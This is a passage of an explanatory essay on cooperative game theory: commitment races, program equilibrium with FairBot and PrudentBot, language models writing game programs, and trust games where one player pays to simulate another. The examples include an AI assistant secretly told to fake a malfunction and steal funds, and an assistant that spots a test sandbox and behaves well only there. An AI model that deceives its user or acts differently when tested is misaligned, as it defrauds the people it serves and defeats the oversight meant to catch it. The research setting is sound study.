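Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into such races. Suppose two people can share 10 dollars if they agree on a division, and one of them considers 5 each fair. If the other demands 6, the first agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding 6 then earns slightly less than 5 on average, however early the other committed to it. If they merely have different ideas of fairness, the deal fails about one time in six, which is much better than certain war. But Dai, who had worked on the problem off and on since 2009, did not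 know how to turn this response into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had only described properties a solution should have, not derived one from first principles.

Another remedy is to commit oneself before modelling the other side. The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this for artificial superintelligence, because an agent cannot give in to a commitment it has not looked at. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. Kokotajlo had earlier made the related point that declining to look at a rival is itself a kind of commitment, in which one acts on one's existing beliefs and hopes that the rival sees this and adapts. If both sides do this and both guess wrong, they end up in conflict.

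A mandatory delay would let each side withdraw a commitment after seeing the other's, but it requires everyone to adopt the same rule and can start a new race over who withdraws last. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems able to make credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands. It also studies what it calls safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties would bargain that leave each at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two sides might agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will resolve the dispute by less destructive means than war. This would limit the damage but would not determine who should get what.

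Updateless agents can face the problem too, even though they choose a policy before they observe anything and can decide then never to reward bullies. A policy chosen early relies on early beliefs, so two updateless drivers who both start out 95 per cent sure that the other will yield will both adopt a policy of not yielding. Such agents need not be afraid of information, because they can learn everything and respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted, but the earlier self still has to decide which information may change her behaviour. If she lets what she learns about a rival change it, he may be able to exploit her, and if she doesn't, she may crash into him. Agents with different starting beliefs will make this decision differently.

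A compromise is to update on the results of one's own calculations but not on observations. An agent who does this never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, though a rival may exploit what she works out about him. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, but later wrote that he was glad he had not been able to commit himself to it.

He has also suggested giving agents a rule against being exploited, which they would apply to their own reasoning as well as to other people's demands. The rule would work only until somebody found a form of exploitation it didn't cover. Dai thought it possible that there is no neat solution, and that agents will go on racing and trading as cleverly as they can. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, pointing out that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is fairly rare because governments suppress it.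 That protection depends on somebody being able to catch the kidnapper, so it wouldn't work against a threatener nobody can reach.

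## Programs that read each other's source code

A program can receive another program's complete code before it moves, whereas people have to guess at one another's intentions from faces and reputations. Suppose two people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by each submitting a program that chooses a move. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Each player gets 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 4 and the other gets 0.

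In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are such a pair. More surprisingly, some pairs that cooperate are too, even though the players care only about themselves and will never meet again.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds that each have 10,000 dollars left to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, a dollar spent on cleaning its own town at 3 units, and a dollar spent on the other's town presumably at nothing. If both clean their own towns, each values the result at 30,000 units, and if both fight global warming, at 40,000. But whatever the other fund does, each gains 10,000 units by switching from global warming to its own town. If AI systems with public code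 manage the funds, either system could make its donation conditional on what the other's code will do.

### Cooperating only with a duplicate

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. The program defects against any other program, so a player who submits something else gets at most 1. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch programs.

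The test compares the programs' text, so adding a comment to one of them is enough to break it, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. A comment has no effect when a program runs, but the codes no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. The same happens if one player writes "if the codes match, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the codes differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so even the two inventors' programs would have defected against each other.

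LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call this program CliqueBot. They consider giving it a list of other acceptable programs, but its programmer would then have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with. The charitable funds could not use CliqueBot if each fund's system needed code for its own causes.

Tests of source code that are looser than an exact match are easy to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

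A better test would depend on what the other program does. A program could run the other one and copy its move, but if both players submit such programs, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program can avoid the endless loop by reasoning about the other program without running it. FairBot, in LaVictoire and colleagues' paper, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

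Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished 2012 draft. This is hard to guess, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both must defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove for every statement that a proof of it would make it true. For example, if it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1.

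Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then goes as follows:

1. By the first FairBot's code, if B is provable, then A is true. By the second's code, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this whole sentence, because it follows from the two programs' code.
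5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The two programs don't need to have the same text. They can be written in different programming languages, and under fairly mild conditions they can even use different systems of axioms.

The same argument also works for mutual defection, even though it is the worse outcome. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. This is FairBot with the two moves swapped, and by the same reasoning two such programs prove that both will defect, so both defect. Searching for proofs can lead to either outcome, so the designer has to make the programs search for a proof of the right one.

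Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled what happens when FairBot meets this mirror image in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their argument swaps "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, in both the programs and the proofs. Valid proofs stay valid and keep their length, so the swapped programs make the swapped moves. The swap also turns FairBot into its mirror image and the mirror image into FairBot, so the two must make opposite moves against each other. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect, while its mirror image cooperates and gets nothing.

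### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever the other program is. It gets 3, although defecting would have brought it 4 at no risk. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The other program will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The other program would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

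CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass, and each cooperates with the other and with copies of itself.

LaVictoire and colleagues use a facetious example to defend taking advantage of CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Somebody with a cold is deciding whether to go out, where she will infect other people. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, though it almost certainly will not mutate. On paper she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a cooperating virus, but nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends. *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the blog Technically Exists, similarly compares CooperateBot to a sign with the word "cooperate"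 on it.

PrudentBot's second test needs stronger axioms than its first. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so the argument depends on its consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an extra axiom for the second test.

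### Proofs of limited length

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a given length, and showed that two FairBots that only search proofs up to a limited length still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

Limits on proof search cause more trouble for programs like PrudentBot, which have to prove that another program's search will fail. Suppose a program defects exactly when its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. FairBot would defect against DefectBot, so this program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove this, which requires a proof that its own search fails against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof may be longer than the search limit, and they trace the difficulty to an open question about how long a proof of limited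 consistency has to be. If the proof is too long, FairBot defects against a partner that cooperates with it.

Duclaux and colleagues also had eight programs compete, including FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. They found equilibria with full cooperation, with no cooperation, and with mutual cooperation 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot at least one time in nine. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, usually with a mix of FairBot, CooperateBot and a program like tit for tat. They had assumed that the doubtful proofs do not fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation.

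This is encouraging, but eight programs are a small sample of what people might submit. Some survivors also remain vulnerable even when every program cooperates. CooperateBot earns as much as FairBot when there are no defectors, but defectors could easily invade a population of only CooperateBots.

### A simulation that ends

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simpler way to avoid the endless loop that can occur when two programs simulate each other. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

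When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has an independent chance ε of cooperating without simulating its opponent. The probability that the chain exceeds *n* simulations is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 1 per cent, fewer than one chain in a hundred exceeds 500 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated. The two programs therefore always cooperate.

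DefectBot does much worse against this program. It gets 4 when the program cooperates outright and 1 when the program simulates it and copies its defection, which gives an average of

4ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε

A cooperator gets 3, so defecting does better only if ε is above two-thirds. Mixing the two moves does not help, because a program that cooperates with probability *p* averages 1 + 3ε + *p*(2 − 3ε), which rises with *p* as long as ε is below two-thirds.

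| Chance of cooperating outright (ε) | Average number of simulations in the chain | What DefectBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 1.003 |
| 1% | 99 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.50 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 3.25 |

A lower ε gives defectors less to exploit but makes the chain of simulations longer. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for AXRP, thought the long chains were wasteful because most of the simulations only call the next one. Oesterheld agreed, but said that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the chain's length at random without running the chain.

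With the larger payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, and an ε of 1 per cent, a defector averages 11,000 dollars against this program. An agent who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem averages the same amount when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. The program is in effect such a predictor, except that it makes no errors about cooperators.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulating program cooperates with the proof-based programs FairBot and PrudentBot, and with a program that looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other will too. These proof-based programs also cooperate with one another, but none of the four cooperates with CliqueBot. PrudentBot needs a small amendment to cooperate with the simulating program, which cooperates even with DefectBot in a fraction ε of cases. A PrudentBot that required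 certain defection against DefectBot would wrongly treat the simulating program as exploitable.

Simulation has a practical advantage when a program is hard to interpret. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run it. They also address a problem with Oesterheld's original program, which fails with three or more players because each program simulates two others, each of those simulates two more, and new simulations start faster than old ones stop.

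Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε sets how many levels of simulation each program runs. Each program removes the first few numbers before passing the list to the programs it simulates, so that all the simulations stop at the same place. With a shared list, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit her to by punishing her. Without one, they cannot sustain all of these outcomes, because two players who need to act together to punish a third may each run a separate simulation of her, and only one may see her defect.

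### Language models as authors and readers

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84 per cent with every name scrambled. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

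This is good evidence that models can work out what a program does, but the task leaves out the information PrudentBot looks for. CooperateBot and tit for tat both cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator, so a model could classify every strategy correctly without being able to identify which would retaliate.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next program, and the programs could also read each other during play. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outscore them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple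 programs similar to tit for tat. Their programs read the opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards.

Interest in code faded because each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could reward and punish its opponent without reading anything. In a one-shot game, a program has no information about its opponent except the code, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether models would invent something like FairBot when they needed it.

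*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, whereas FairBot would require a proof. In Duclaux and colleagues' project, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines that state and prove the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The work took about two months.

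### Does the partner's choice depend on mine?

Reading the other program's code can be worth a good deal to a conditional cooperator. Suppose half the programs in a population are FairBots, a fifth are CooperateBots and the rest are DefectBots. A newcomer's average earnings depend on what she submits:

| Program submitted | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
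| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |

FairBot earns 0.3 more than CooperateBot because it detects partners that will defect. PrudentBot earns a further 0.2 because it also detects partners that would cooperate even if it defected. A forecast of the partner's move provides only the first gain. FairBot and CooperateBot would both cooperate with the newcomer's FairBot, so a perfect forecast would be the same for both, but only FairBot's cooperation depends on hers. To get the second gain, the newcomer needs to know what the partner would have done if she had defected.

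PrudentBot tests whether it could defect without losing its partner's cooperation by checking how the partner treats DefectBot. Because DefectBot is a different program, the test can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a partner cooperates with DefectBot but otherwise behaves like FairBot. PrudentBot defects against this partner, the partner defects in return, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. Suppose instead that a partner checks for DefectBot's code and defects against it, but cooperates with everyone else. PrudentBot cooperates with this partner and gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting.

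Filan suggested a more direct test, in which a program looks for a proof that if it defects, the other will still cooperate. Oesterheld found this more principled than PrudentBot's test but expected trouble with it. A program that will cooperate has to reason about a defection that never happens, so even with access to its partner's code, it faces the same problem of counterpossibles as FDT.

Even a partner whose code says "always cooperate" may not be safe to exploit. Oesterheld described a player who submits such a program, CooperateBot, half the time, and otherwise submits a program that cooperates only with those who would cooperate with CooperateBot. An opponent who always defects gets 4 from the first program and 1 from the second, an average of 2.5, but would get 3 by cooperating with both. She could do better still by defecting only against the second program, so the player needs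 a third program to punish that, and so on. She therefore has to consider who wrote the code in front of her and what else they might have submitted. An expert on program equilibrium might well be simulating how she treats CooperateBot, though nobody runs such simulations on behalf of a cold virus.

The newcomer also benefits from being easy to read. FairBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it may defect against a cooperative program simply because the code is too convoluted to analyse. A defector gains by being unreadable against FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Being easy to read does little for a program that cooperates unconditionally. If the FairBots in this population were PrudentBots, CooperateBot's average would fall from 2.1 to 0.6.

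### What the designer causes

None of this requires the players to accept FDT. Submitting a program causes the other program to read it, and so causes the other program's move. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this approach involves viewing the game from outside, as people choosing programs, where ordinary game theory applies. In the population above, a CDT designer compares the four averages and submits PrudentBot, without needing to believe that her choice controls anything it does not cause.

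She needs some reason to expect conditional cooperators, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If she is sure of meeting DefectBot, she gets 1 whether she uses DefectBot, FairBot or PrudentBot. But against the three kinds of opponent in the table, PrudentBot never earns less than DefectBot, and it earns more if there is any chance of meeting FairBot.

Critch nevertheless concludes that causal decision theory (CDT) is an inadequate framework for programs that read each other's code. He observes that a program returns its move after the other program has read its code, so the benefit of cooperating comes through that earlier reading. A program that itself uses CDT to choose its move would defect, because the move can no longer affect what the other program has read. FairBot could predict this from the code and would defect too. A designer who follows CDT therefore has a causal reason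 not to submit a CDT program, just as a CDT agent in the desert has a reason to bind herself to pay the driver.

The designer of an FDT program would not need to foresee the problem. The program would cooperate with FairBot, because it would treat FairBot's move as depending on its own output, and it would defect against CooperateBot. Technically Exists presents FairBot and PrudentBot as products of a "proof-based" relative of FDT, but both follow fixed rules and neither compares expected utilities. Conitzer and Oesterheld would like a theory of how the program itself should reason, partly because a system that could discover such rules for itself would be useful. FDT offers an answer in principle, but it still lacks a general method for determining what depends on what.

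The designer's choice of program can causally influence the other program only if the other program reads the code that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can replace one program with another that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players can always do this, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A CDT designer would display FairBot and run DefectBot. An FDT designer facing a stranger would do the same, unless she thought the stranger's choice of program depended on hers in some way other than through the code.

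## Paying to simulate the other player

Programs like FairBot read each other's code for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and she must pay to do so. She will pay only if she is unsure what the simulation will show, and the other player knows this.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and siphon off all $150,000.

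| | The assistant cooperates | The assistant cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25,000 for each | −100,000 for her, 150,000 for Bobble |
| Alice walks out | nothing for either | nothing for either |

Trusting the assistant is worthwhile for Alice only if the chance of cheating is below 20 per cent. But if she trusts it, Bobble earns more by cheating, so she walks out and neither of them makes any money.

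Bobble then shares enough of the source code for Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and find out exactly what it will do. The assistant cannot detect the sandbox, or at least cannot react to it. If Alice pays for the simulation, she will trust the assistant if it cooperates in the sandbox and walk out if it cheats.

### How often Bobble cheats and Alice looks

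Alice always simulating and Bobble always cooperating is not a stable outcome. If Alice were sure that Bobble would cooperate, she would save the $7,000 and trust it without simulating, and Bobble would then prefer to cheat. In the equilibrium that simulation makes possible, both players randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between two options.

1. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble cheats. Trusting blindly is worth 25,000(1 − *d*) − 100,000*d* to Alice. Simulating is worth 25,000(1 − *d*) − 7,000, because she never hands her money to a cheat. The two are equal when 100,000*d* = 7,000, so *d* is 7 per cent.
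2. Let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates. A cooperative assistant earns Bobble 25,000 whether she simulates or trusts it blindly. A cheating one earns 150,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates, or 150,000(1 − *s*) on average. The two are equal when 1 − *s* is 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

Alice then gains 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000, or $16,250, on average, and Bobble gains $25,000. Bobble cheats without Alice having looked only about 1.2 per cent of the time. If they could have relied on each other, each would have gained $25,000, so Alice bears the whole cost of the distrust.

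The bad equilibrium still exists. If Bobble cheats more than 72 per cent of the time, a simulation is too unlikely to show a cooperative assistant to be worth $7,000, so Alice leaves without running one. Simulation lets the two trust each other, but they still have to expect the better equilibrium in order to reach it.

### Why cheaper simulation does not mean more simulation

In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six at any price between zero and $20,000, and only Bobble's strategy changes with the price.

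| Price of a simulation | Bobble cheats | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23,750 | 25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16,250 | 25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6,250 | 25,000 |
| Above $20,000 | 20% or more | never | 0 | 0 |

Alice's rate of simulation has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and cheating. Bobble's payoffs do not include the price of simulation, so her rate does not depend on it. Bobble's rate of cheating has to keep Alice indifferent between simulating and not, and her payoffs do include the price. When the price is low, a small risk of cheating is enough to make simulating worthwhile, so Bobble rarely cheats. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the simulator's behaviour stays constant as the price changes and the other player's changes linearly, except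 at a finite number of prices, including zero, where the equilibrium itself changes. Below zero, Alice would be paid to simulate, so she would always do it, and Bobble would always cooperate.

Alice trusts the assistant blindly one time in six, even though she has no history with it. In repeated games, a player can base this kind of trust on experience. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring and models agents who give up some of their payoff to check what their partners did, and who can learn to check less often. In a wide range of repeated social dilemmas, evolution favoured agents who did not always check. Their trust increased cooperation when the temptation to defect was strong or when agents sometimes made mistakes.

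### Who gains from simulation

Simulation can help both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one cannot trust the other. Kovařík and colleagues define a "generalised trust game" as one in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action. They prove that, leaving aside certain ties in the payoffs, every such game has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both if the price of simulation is low enough. Alice's dealings with Bobble are an example.

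If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulator. Suppose Bob picks a number from 1 to 10. Alice wins $1 from him if she guesses it and pays him $1 if she doesn't, so she loses 80 cents a game on average. If she can simulate him for 10 cents, she will do so every time and gain 90 cents a game, while Bob loses $1.

More surprisingly, when Alice simulates Bob, sometimes only Bob benefits. In the following game, the first number in each pair is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

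| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so she plays down, which gives her 2 and him 1. But if Bob expects her to simulate him, he does better with right, because she will predict it and respond with up. If simulating him lowers her payoff by 0.1, there is a second equilibrium in which she simulates him half the time. She then gets 0.95 on average and Bob gets 2. Simulation is optional, but once Bob usually plays right, her best options are to play up or to simulate him, and neither gives her much more than 1. She would prefer Bob to know that she couldn't simulate him, just as a driver in a game of chicken would rather wear a blindfold.

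Simulation harms both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose Alice invites Bob to join a start-up that would bring each of them 100. Bob will keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. If Alice guessed the password correctly, her payoff would rise to 200 and Bob's would fall to −10. If she guessed wrong, she would go to prison, a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she would never guess, and Bob can safely join. But if she can simulate his choice of password for less than 100, she will want to do so and rob him. Bob foresees this and declines, so both lose the start-up.

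Sometimes an intermediate price for simulation is best. Suppose Bob can either join Alice's start-up or draw her into a rigged guessing game, in which she will almost certainly lose 150 to him unless she simulates him. If simulation is free, she will use it to steal from him, so he stays away. If she can't afford it, he will choose the rigged game, so she stays away. At a price of 101, simulation costs slightly more than she could gain by stealing, but less than the 150 she could lose in the rigged game. In one equilibrium at this price, she simulates a quarter of the time and Bob nearly always chooses the start-up. Alice gets nearly 100 on average, and Bob gets 75.

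There is probably no efficient way to tell whether simulation will help both players in an arbitrary game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution. It becomes easy if simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff only slightly and no two payoffs are the same.

### A robot with its own coin

In all these examples, a simulation shows Alice exactly what the other player will do, even if he decides by tossing a coin. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Bob sends a robot to act for him, and the robot has a source of randomness that Alice cannot predict. By simulating it, she learns how likely it is to cooperate but not whether it will cooperate this time.

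The payoffs in their trust game are slightly different. If Alice lends Bob $100,000, a cooperative robot earns each of them $20,000, while a cheating one takes the whole loan. A simulation costs $2,000. If it showed her exactly what the robot would do, there would be an equilibrium like the one with Bobble, in which Alice gains $17,600 on average and Bob $20,000. With an unpredictable robot, that equilibrium unravels:

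1. Suppose Bob intends to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, because Alice will not walk out over a 1 per cent risk.
2. The same reasoning takes him down to 85 per cent. At that rate, trusting the robot is worth 0.85 × 20,000 − 0.15 × 100,000, or $2,000, to Alice, which just covers the simulation.
3. He can go lower still, because Alice has already spent the $2,000 by the time she sees the rate. She will trust the robot as long as doing so is worth more than nothing. So Bob lowers the rate to 100/120, or about 83 per cent.
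4. At 83 per cent, trusting the robot is worth nothing to Alice, and she cannot recover the price of the simulation. She therefore doesn't simulate. If she trusted the robot blindly, Bob would send one that always cheats, so she walks out.

Any price above zero has this effect. In the game with Bobble, the cooperation rate would fall to 80 per cent. Kovařík and colleagues also prove a general version in the 2024 paper. If the simulated player sees the simulator's move before he acts, learning his probabilities cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The proof assumes that he never chooses a response when another would leave both better off. The trust game meets the condition on timing because the robot's choice matters only after Alice has lent the money.

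Bob loses as much as anyone from his robot's unpredictability. If he could show Alice the random numbers his robot would use, he would gain $20,000 on average. A player who wants others to trust him may therefore need to reveal his code and also give up private randomness.

The benefit returns in some more complex games. In one, Alice can trust the robot partially, for example by secretly registering her business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. Partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses only $25,000 to Bob if it cheats. Full trust is better for her than partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88 per cent. Bob has the robot cooperate just that often, because at a lower rate Alice would trust him only partially and he would earn much less. At that rate, trusting the robot is worth about $5,900 to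 her, so she can spend some of that on simulation.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88 per cent robot but sometimes sends one that always cheats. Alice sometimes simulates the robot, then either trusts it fully or walks out. Otherwise, she trusts it partially without simulating it. If simulation costs $2,000, Bob sends the cheating robot 8 per cent of the time and Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200. Both do worse than if she could predict the robot exactly, but better than nothing. The result holds in general only if Bob gains enough from full trust that he does not want to settle for less.

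Simulation can also help if the players have to coordinate before the question of trust arises. Suppose Alice and Bob must both choose the same one of two projects, but they prefer different ones. If they succeed, Alice can still withdraw with a payoff of 9 or 10, whereas staying out from the start gives her only about 1. Bob's robot will cheat often enough that trusting it is worth no more to Alice than withdrawing. But withdrawing at that stage still gives her much more than staying out, so simulating the robot to learn which project it will choose can leave her better off.

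Bob benefits from being unpredictable when he has a secret to protect. Alice can learn that his robot picks passwords at random without learning which password it will pick. Kovařík and colleagues combine the password problem with the partial-trust game to produce a case where both players benefit if Alice learns the robot's probabilities, but not if she learns its exact actions.

### Who should pay for the simulation

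The simulated player can often influence how much the simulation costs. Kovařík and colleagues point out that Bob might obscure his robot's design if he is in conflict with Alice. If he wants her trust, he might make the design easier to understand, or even subsidise her analysis.

Bobble earns $25,000 if a simulation costs Alice anything between zero and $20,000, so it gains a lot by bringing the price below $20,000 but nothing by lowering it further. If a simulation costs $30,000, Alice would walk out. But if Bobble offers to pay $12,000 of this whenever she simulates, she pays only $18,000. In the new equilibrium she gains $2,500 on average, while Bobble spends $10,000 on average and keeps $15,000 of its $25,000. If the simulation costs only $7,000, any subsidy reduces Bobble's profit. Bobble benefits from a cheaper simulation only if Alice would not otherwise simulate it, whereas Parfit's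 hitchhiker benefited from every improvement in the driver's accuracy because the driver always looked at her face.

When a simulation costs less than $20,000, Alice, rather than Bobble, has a reason to invest in better tools. Each dollar off the price is worth $1.25 to her, about 83 cents because she pays less for simulations and the rest because Bobble cheats less. She would also do better by paying for the simulation in advance, if Bobble could see that she was certain to use it. Bobble would then always cooperate, and she would gain $18,000 instead of $16,250.

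Kovařík and colleagues doubt that Bob could make simulation entirely free. Even if he paid Alice to do it, she would be tempted to examine the robot less carefully and keep some of the money. A company would also find it hard to prove that what it has revealed matches how its product will behave. Bobble could give Alice fake source code or change the code after she has tested it, and a capable enough assistant might recognise the sandbox and behave well only there. Any of these would restore the temptation to cheat, so an honest company has reason to pay for safeguards against them too.

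### When reading and being readable both cost something

Bobble gives up nothing by sharing its code, but other agents may need resources to be easy to read. Dimitry Rtischev, an economist at Gakushuin University in Tokyo, models a population in which agents must spend resources both to read others and to be readable. *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality* (2012) gives numerical examples and was published in 2016 as *Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents*.

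Leaders move first and responders second. A leader with "mindsight" can see how a transparent responder makes decisions, but this ability slightly reduces the leader's payoff in every game. Other leaders are blind. Transparency also slightly reduces a responder's payoff in every game, even if nobody looks, and opaque responders avoid this reduction. A responder is "act-rational" if he always makes the most profitable reply to the leader's move. He is "rule-rational" if he follows the rule that would earn him the most against a leader who could see it. Agents who earn more leave more offspring.

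In the trust game, a leader starts with 100 and can invest any part of it with a responder, whose work multiplies the investment by five. An act-rational responder keeps everything, while a rule-rational one returns 105 if the leader invests all 100 and nothing otherwise. Mindsight costs 2 per game and transparency costs 1.

A population in which every leader can read responders and every responder is transparent and honest does not last. Blind leaders who assume that everybody is honest get the same returns without paying to read. Once these leaders are common, opaque responders can cheat them. The only uniform population that resists invasion has blind, suspicious leaders and opaque, selfish responders, and nobody in it invests.

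There is also a mixed population in which all the types present earn equally well:

| | All blind, opaque and selfish | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who can read | 0% | 21.2% |
| Responders who are transparent and honest | 0% | 98% |
| Average payoff of leaders | 100 | 102.9 |
| Average payoff of responders | 0 | 394 |
| Games in which a responder cheats an investor | 0% | 1.6% |

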